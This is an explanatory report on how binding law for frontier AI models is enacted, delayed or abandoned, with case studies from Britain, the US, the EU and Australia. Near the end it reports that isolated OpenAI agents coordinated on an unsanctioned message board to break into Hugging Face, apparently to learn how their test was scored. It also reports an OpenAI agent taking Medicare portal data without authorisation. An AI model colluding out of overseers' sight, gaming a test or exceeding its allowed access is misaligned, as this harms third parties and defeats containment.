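# How binding national law on the most capable AI models is enacted, delayed or abandoned

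## What makes a rule on frontier AI binding

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy on companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments began to give it serious attention in 2023, when the White House collected safety promises from leading developers and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The European Union was already negotiating a law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. South Korea and several American states have since passed laws too, while Britain and the US federal government still rely mainly on promises. Binding rules and promises can be hard to tell apart, because a government can publish an "order" or "code" that every developer is free to ignore.

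### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most legislatures have identified these models by the amount of computation used to train them, because the frontier moves and a statute cannot just refer to "the best models". EU law starts from the wider term "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Most such models are far less capable than frontier models. The EU places the most capable ones in a further category, systemic risk, which refers to large-scale risks and brings extra duties.

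In this report, binding law means a rule made under legal authority whose breach carries a legal consequence, such as a fine or an order. A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise, and no court or regulator can enforce the promise itself. A company that breaks such a promise may, however, have misled its customers or investors, and a court may punish it for that under the law on deception.

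Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, examines frontier models before release, but it does so by agreement with their developers rather than under a binding rule. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reported that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models, and that AISI scientists were testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A body with a legal right of access would not have to negotiate to keep it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the broader point that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee any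 action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, which is presumably when the public would most want the government's view to prevail.

### Instruments ranked by force

A company's promise is the weakest instrument. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six accepted deadlines in December. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish. The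 deadlines make the promises easier to check, but they do not make them binding. A company that missed one would risk embarrassment and an annoyed administration, not a fine.

A government code ranks a little higher. A public body writes or endorses it, and a company can usually depart from it without breaking the law. Without a statute behind it, a code has little more force than a promise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that decline must show this by other means.

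An executive order is an instruction from the American president that binds federal agencies. It reaches private companies only where an existing statute gives the president power over them, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. President Biden's order of October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems and relied on a 1950 statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that this also revoked its testing and reporting requirements.

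Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the same legal form but much less force over developers. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The ranking therefore reflects the most that each type of instrument can do, and a particular example may do far less.

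Rules can also constrain developers in practice before they become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed federal licensing regime would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If that is right, developers are already under strong pressure to follow the voluntary framework. But a developer that refused would not breach the order, and an administration that lost interest could let the practice lapse without anyone else's approval.

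Some statutes only authorise a minister or agency to make detailed rules later, through secondary legislation. Such an act is law and is harder to undo than an executive order, but a developer may have no new duties when it passes. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill works partly in this way. It covers essential services such as energy and drinking water and does not regulate frontier developers as such. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent a repeat. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government has also left the details of the bill's duties on supply-chain risk to secondary legislation.

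The strongest instrument is a statute that itself contains duties and penalties. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), are both such statutes. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion.

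### From announcement to first penalty

Even the strongest kind of rule begins as an announcement, and many go no further. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to do so. After an announcement, a ministry usually consults by publishing proposals and inviting comments. Consultation improves drafting, but it also gives opponents time to organise, and an undecided government can delay a decision by consulting again.

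Someone must then draft the law. On 4 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier proposals in the US Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but it was still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate before formally introducing a bill. Even if it had been introduced, it would lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passed first, because all unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends.

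Even a government with a large majority can be slow to pass a law. Britain's ministers announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. It had not passed by the end of the parliamentary session, and Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) records that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed it would carry over into the next. Without the carry-over, ministers would have had to start again. In October 2026, 27 months after the announcement, Narayan told Parliament that the bill was still in the House of Lords.

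Once a legislature has passed a bill, the head of state or governor must assent. This is a formality in Britain but not in the United States, where California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in 2024.

Even after assent, nobody has to comply with a provision until it commences, or starts to apply. Commencement often comes later, and different parts of one act can have different dates. *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*, by ADS, the trade body for British aerospace and defence companies, explains that the cyber security bill will come into force in phases after Royal Assent. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the European Commission could enforce them with fines only from August 2026. Under the SAFE draft, the US Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once,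 but most other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI advances. A gap that long also gives opponents a second chance, since a legislature can postpone a date with a very short amendment, which is less conspicuous than repeal.

A minister may also never make the detailed rules, or may make weak ones. Even when a statute needs few such rules, officials must still make decisions about it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, noted that California was still deciding how to implement SB 53 more than a year after passing it, and that its choices had consequences for AI governance well beyond the state.

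Enforcement is the last step. An authority must find a breach, hear the company's side and defend its decision in court, and it may choose not to start. South Korea announced a grace period of at least a year for fines under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The EU's data protection regulation gives some idea of the usual lag. It applied from May 2018, the French regulator imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, in January 2019, and Google's appeal lasted until June 2020. The duties bound companies throughout, but until an authority has collected a penalty, companies have little evidence for estimating what a breach would cost.

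### Who can start a law and who can stop it

A bill's chance of stalling depends on the number of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a law can change. A parliamentary system such as Britain's has few. The government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls its timetable, and the House of Lords can delay most bills but seldom stops them, so ministers generally decide which bills become law. The Commons committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, but it can only recommend that ministers fill them. In the United States, any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which is why there are so many. Either chamber can stop a bill, as can 41 of the 100 senators on most legislation, or the president, whose veto Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The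 states also pass their own laws, but Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption. In the EU, the Commission has an almost exclusive right to propose legislation, and a proposal becomes law only if both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, agree to it. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, as it did in 2025 with a directive on liability for harm from AI.

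This comparison includes the EU's AI Act, although it is not national law, because EU regulations apply directly in all 27 member states. The Act's duties bind developers without any national parliament having to pass a law. The Commission itself enforces those duties for general-purpose models.

### Compute thresholds

A developer needs to know whether a law applies to its model, preferably before it spends the money to train it. The usual device is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A standard approximation gives the total:

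training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the figure for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, so this model would face extra duties there. It would fall well short of 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold and was the main one in Biden's order. With the same training data, a model would need about 1.1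 trillion parameters to cross California's threshold.

The main weakness of the measure is that it counts what goes into a model, while the law is concerned with what the model can do. Training methods improve, so each year developers can reach a given level of capability with less computation, and a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models its drafters had in mind. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, comes to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to reason at length about a question, although this can add a great deal to its abilities.

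Defenders usually reply that a threshold is only a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, a regulator can check the figure against records of hardware use, and small companies fall far below the threshold. The law can also allow corrections. The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold may argue that it does not present such risk. These provisions answer the complaint about harmless models above the threshold fairly well. They are less convincing on dangerous models below it, because the regulator can designate such a model only after learning of it, and by then the model may be in use.

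The White House order of June 2026 sets no compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" based on classified tests of cyber capability. These tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they cover only one kind of danger. Developers cannot look up the threshold, so they have to ask the government whether their models qualify. That may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a fine based on a secret threshold would be much harder to defend in court.

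### Status in early December 2026

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. In the table, "enacted" means the law has passed and received assent, regardless of when it takes effect.

| Jurisdiction | Binding frontier rules |
|---|---|
| European Union | In force |
| South Korea | In force |
| California | In force |
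| New York | Enacted |
| Illinois | Enacted |
| United States (federal) | None; proposals in Congress |
| United Kingdom | None; no frontier bill introduced |

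## Why governments begin with voluntary commitments, and where these fail

The White House and the British government started with promises from frontier developers, largely because they were quick to obtain. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2023 seven companies had agreed to safety commitments at the White House. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and took more than three years to adopt it.

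### What each side gains

Governments in 2023 also had little capacity to enforce a law on frontier models. Few officials knew how to test the models, while the developers had access to them and employed most of the people who understood them. Britain asked for access rather than demanding it, which allowed it to set up AISI in November 2023 and learn by testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, safety organisations abroad use its evaluation software, and it has recruited specialists into government for less than private-sector pay. AISI also brings a diplomatic benefit, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), by keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful AI agents.

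A company that makes a voluntary commitment can choose how to meet it and can change its methods without waiting for a legislature. It also gets expert testing from a body that cannot fine it over the results. It gains some influence over later law too, because drafters tend to copy what companies already do. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind many had already promised.

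Voluntary commitments can also make a law less likely, because they can calm public concern and politicians may decide that they do not need one. This can happen even when the commitments are meant to be temporary, as the White House commitments officially were. The companies said they intended to observe them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

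Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. They agreed to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models and let outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society and apply AI to large social problems. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Several of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so they did not cover the products the companies were already selling.

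At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, went further. Each agreed to publish a framework stating when a model's risks would become intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The promise is strong as written, because it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite the framework later.

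Government testing grew out of an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where leading developers accepted that governments should examine models before release. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that MPs on a 2024 inquiry worried that the British institute could not get access to some developers' models. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the MPs urged the next government to name any developer that refused access.

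The American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and kept it working with both companies.

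In a June 2026 order, President Trump then asked agencies for a voluntary framework on early access, and reports of one followed in August. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes growing concern about the lack of transparency around the framework. Secrecy may be reasonable for tests of cyber weapons, but it removes the main advantage of a public promise, which is that outsiders can compare the promise with what the company does.

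### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Economists studied this kind of arrangement in environmental policy long before frontier AI existed. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), describe a regulator negotiating with a polluting firm while a legislature may or may not pass a law. If the talks fail, the firm faces the cost of the law with some probability. A firm that cares only about cost will therefore accept a voluntary agreement up to this limit:

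highest acceptable voluntary cost = probability of a law × cost of that law

Suppose a law on testing would cost a developer $10 million a year. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the developer will spend up to $3 million a year to avert it. If the chance falls to 5%, the limit falls to $500,000. A voluntary testing programme costing $2 million a year is worthwhile for the company in the first case but not in the second, even though the model is just as dangerous.

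A weaker threat of legislation also lowers the minimum the regulator should accept. If the law would be worth 20 to the public and has a 0.3 probability of passing, the regulator can expect 6 from waiting, so it should reject any promise worth less than that. At a probability of 0.05 it can expect only 1, and a nearly empty promise becomes acceptable. This may partly explain why governments with little prospect of passing a law present modest commitments as achievements. The two sides' bargaining power determines where they settle between the regulator's minimum and the firm's limit.

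*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, adds the public to this account. Citizens have to spend time and money to organise and lobby, so firms can restrain themselves just enough that lobbying is no longer worth the trouble. Consistent with this, US data showed that firms cut toxic chemical releases more where conservation groups had more members, which the economists treated as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

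The simple formula assumes that a promise removes the threat of a law completely. A promise that only lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1 is worth (0.3 − 0.1) × 10, or 2. The formula also treats the industry as a single firm. A law would bind every developer, so each benefits when its rivals' good behaviour makes a law less likely, and each is tempted to leave the expense to them. Some companies may even want a law, if it would burden smaller competitors more or reassure customers. Finally, the formula leaves out how the probability of a law changes as companies lobby and incidents alarm voters.

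The formula explains why a company signs a promise but not why it would keep it, which is probably the most serious omission for AI. Suppose that keeping a promise costs 2, that outsiders would notice one breach in four, and that exposure would raise the chance of the law by 0.4. With the cost of the law at 10, the expected cost of a breach is 0.25 × 0.4 × 10, or 1, so a company that considered only these costs would break the promise. If outsiders noticed every breach, the expected cost would be 4 and the company would keep it.

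For example, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members did. The programme had no effective penalty for members that ignored its principles, so a polluter could join for the reputation and keep polluting much as before.

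### Scores for keeping promises

Researchers who check whether AI companies keep their promises mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to grade all sixteen signatories on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

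A score of zero means that a company published nothing that earned a point. The company may still have protected its weights, since it has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. They still matter for the choice between promises and law, because a government cannot sensibly rely on a promise it cannot check.

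*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, which suggests that much of the shortfall did not come from a lack of known methods. The scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies kept them.

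Voluntary commitments can leave an alleged breach unresolved. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took more than a month to publish a detailed account of its safety tests. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The argument stopped there because the commitments did not set a deadline for publishing test results or name anyone to rule on complaints.

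### AISI loses access in September 2026

Earlier in 2026 the British government could still cite a good record. A minister told Parliament, in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. The minister said this included Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed finance ministers.

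On 1 September Anthropic launched a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, writes that the company had never before bypassed the institute. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It said that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic did let comparable American bodies test the model, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

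AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week, so the problem at first seemed limited to one company. By 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) was citing reports that AISI would not get new models from either developer.

The official response was mild. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already asked in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked another company. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a different committee in a letter on 23 September only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This threat of regulation is unlikely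 to make a developer change its plans.

MPs could question AISI directly on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that AISI appeared with senior officials, after panels of former employees and current representatives of the developers. AISI was testing the latest models by the time Narayan reported to Parliament later that month on the talks over access, so the interruption seems to have been short.

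American policy probably mattered in this episode at least as much as the factor in the formula above, the threat of legislation, which was weak because Britain had not introduced a frontier bill. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of the previous Mythos model, and *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington gave Britain "zero chance" of an exemption. A developer that depended on the US government's approval might have kept its next model from a foreign institute even if it expected a British law. The economic model includes only one government, but AISI needed Washington's tolerance as well as the companies' goodwill.

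### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements on 18 November 2026. Ministers or companies could narrow some of them immediately, but others exist because a legal power is missing.

| Gap | Possible without a new statute | Possible only with a statute |
|---|---|---|
| I. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Ministers publish thresholds | Developers must observe them |
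| II. Access to models | AISI negotiates | AISI has a right of access |
| III. Independent verification | Developers invite evaluators | Evaluators can insist on the full evidence |
| IV. Internal use, training and containment | Developers adopt their own controls | An authority inspects and penalises |
| V. Safety evidence before release | Developers publish test results | Release depends on adequate evidence |
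| VI. Mandatory incident reporting | Developers report by choice | Developers must report |
| VII. Power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers ask a company to stop | Ministers or a regulator order it to stop |
| VIII. Irreversible release | Developers delay releasing weights | Developers must meet conditions first |
| IX. Liability and redress | Courts develop existing law | Parliament makes developers liable |
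| X. Whistleblowers | Companies drop gagging clauses | Staff gain wider legal protection |

Statutory access, mandatory reporting and the power to halt a model are the clearest cases for legislation, because a voluntary version would not be equivalent. That legislation need not be a frontier AI act. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a clause tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause, it could close part of the gap in statutory access, at least for cyber security.

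One weakness of voluntary incident reporting is that the company with the most embarrassing incident has the most reason to keep quiet. A duty to report would also protect candid companies from looking worse than secretive ones. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), MPs proposed to ask the developers whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs of failing human control. Most of these could happen inside a company without anyone outside noticing.

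The committee soon had its own example of the difficulty of verification. Anthropic had let METR, an independent evaluator, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. The published report was redacted, and Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked for the full text. On 4 December, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing passages could help other developers go faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), replying that day under the same title, asked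 for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Both positions are reasonable. Publishing a method for faster AI development could well make the race worse, and Anthropic did more than it had to by giving METR access. But the company being assessed also decided how much of the assessment MPs could read. A statute could let an official body see such material in confidence, as tax authorities and medicines regulators routinely do with trade secrets.

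METR's finding also shows why the lack of controls on internal use is a separate gap. A developer may use a powerful model for research well before releasing it, or may never release it, and a testing agreement tied to release would miss this use. AISI is worried about such use, and the prime minister read from a letter by the institute at a hearing on 30 November. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained highly uncertain (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

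Irreversible release means publishing a model's weights, after which anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. A statute could impose conditions on British releases, but the committee notes that most of the leading open and closed models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A statute is therefore needed, but it would only partly close this gap.

Courts could partly address liability by applying existing negligence law, but only after people had been harmed, and it would take many years. They would also have to deal with contracts written to protect developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, because those businesses are often less able to identify the risks. Only Parliament could change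 this freedom quickly and for every contract.

How well whistleblowers are protected depends heavily on which risks the law recognises. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. American statutes protect people who report breaches of the law, but the dangers he and others feared were not yet illegal. British law is somewhat better because it already covers workers who disclose a likely danger to health or safety. Ministers can also use secondary legislation to add to the list of bodies that may receive such disclosures. Britain could therefore close part of the gap in protection without a new act, but this would do little for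 an employee in California.

That leaves defining acceptable harm, a task ministers could start without Parliament. They would have to settle questions on which experts differ. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A duty to keep risk at an acceptable level would mean little until someone defined that level.

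### The case for staying voluntary

This disagreement is also a good reason to be cautious about legislating. Tests of frontier models are still crude, and a statute that named today's tests could force companies to pay for measurements that researchers have since abandoned. AISI can change a test as soon as it finds a better one.

Some supporters of legislation also oppose making AISI the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. This is plausible, because engineers may show a weakness to visiting researchers who will help fix it, but a company's lawyers would want to review anything sent to a body that could fine it. The institute nevertheless favours a narrow frontier safety law, with technical details left for later. AISI could continue testing models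 while another body enforced a duty on companies to give it access. Companies might still become more guarded, since test results could reach the enforcer, but this is a weaker objection than the one to making AISI the regulator.

Voluntary agreements can also provide the same protection for less money, because each company chooses the least expensive method. Suppose complying with the law in the earlier example would cost the developer 10, but providing the same protection voluntarily would cost 7, and protection rises in proportion to spending. With a 0.3 chance of a law, the developer will spend up to 3, which buys about 43 per cent (3/7) of the law's protection. Waiting for the legislature yields an expected 30 per cent. On these figures, a regulator does better to take the deal, provided it can get the developer to spend the full 3 and the developer keeps its word.

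The calculation fits an American president, who has little control over whether a law passes, better than a British prime minister with a Commons majority. The prime minister can probably pass a law, so the alternative to the 43 per cent is much closer to the law's full protection. A British government might still prefer the voluntary agreement if it expected developers to respond to a law by withholding their models from Britain, or if it was not yet sure what to require.

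## How incidents and public alarm turn into bills

An accident or scandal can sharply raise the chance of a law within days, but most produce only a few weeks of headlines. Political scientists usually argue that an accident leads to a law only if the law is more or less ready when the accident happens.

### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known version of this answer in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The book drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and pressure groups work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics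 stream consists of elections, changes of administration, lobbying and the public mood.

A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift. A policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone who has invested time and reputation in a proposal, can then present it as the solution. The window usually closes soon, because the public loses interest, a sympathetic minister leaves, or the government does just enough to seem to have dealt with the problem.

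Kingdon mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda and wrote much less about how proposals survive a final vote. His account is also too easy to apply in hindsight, since anyone can find a policy window behind a law that passed. A fair test requires checking, before the outcome is known, whether a drafted proposal exists and whether the people who could pass it want to.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies one kind of trigger, the focusing event, which it defines as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over liability for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Hurricanes changed federal policy much less, although they did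 great damage. Birkland's explanation was that organised groups had proposals to promote on earthquakes and oil spills, but not on hurricanes.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

American law in the 1950s required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, the drug could go on sale. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in December 1959, mainly because he thought drugs cost too much, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill to weaken drug patents and require proof of effectiveness. The industry fought the bill, and in June 1962 a Senate committee removed much of it after administration officials and senators' staff held a meeting that excluded Kefauver.

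By then doctors in Europe had linked thalidomide, a sedative, to severe malformations in newborns. It eventually affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence, though the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* ran her story on its front page, after Kefauver's staff suggested it to the reporter.

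Congress then restored and strengthened much of what the committee had removed. Neither chamber recorded a vote against the final bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article. New drugs now needed explicit approval from the FDA, based on evidence that they were effective as well as safe.

The case closely fits Kingdon's model, including the role of the policy entrepreneur, but the law only loosely addressed the scandal. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the effectiveness rule would not have stopped it, and Kelsey had already kept it off the market under the old law. Kefauver also lost the patent provisions he cared about most. The scandal got a law passed quickly and helped decide which parts of the bill survived, but most of the content was in the bill before the scandal.

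### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

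British MPs held hearings, and members of the US Congress introduced bills, none of which had passed by early December. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The lawsuit may reveal internal documents that help people drafting later bills, but it also gives legislators who would rather not act a reason to wait for the court.

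### Australia drops one law and announces another

Australia proposed binding AI rules well before it had an incident. The government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) put forward ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, on matters such as testing, transparency and accountability. *AI Mandatory Guardrails in High-Risk Settings* (2024), a summary by the recruitment trade body APSCo, notes that the paper offered three ways of enacting them, including a standalone act like the EU's. The guardrails would have applied to organisations that deployed high-risk AI as well as those that developed it, so many ordinary Australian businesses had a reason to object.

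Ed Husic, the minister behind Australia's proposed mandatory AI guardrails, lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the proposal. The National AI Plan of December 2025 then dropped the guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that this gave business what it wanted. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, thought that avoiding big legal changes made sense because the plan mainly aimed to attract data centres. They doubted the government's claim that existing law was adequate, because there was a long backlog of reforms on privacy, consumer protection and automated decisions.

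The Australian Government's plan still left open the option of regulating further. *Keep Australians safe*, its chapter on risk, set up an AI Safety Institute to advise existing regulators and promised that ministers would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

By mid-2026 Australia's governing Labor party was split between members who wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier companies and members who wanted tight restrictions (Middleton, *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tried to settle the argument with a speech on 15 July, just before the party's national conference. The mandatory rules he proposed covered large data centres. Operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they used and meet water-efficiency standards (Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory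 AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026). He also created an Office of AI to coordinate policy.

On 18 June, four weeks before the speech, an OpenAI agent had taken information without authorisation from a public-facing government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. Albanese did not know about the breach when he spoke. OpenAI told the government only in September, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the company apologised for both the breach and the slow response. Emails and texts published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra too.

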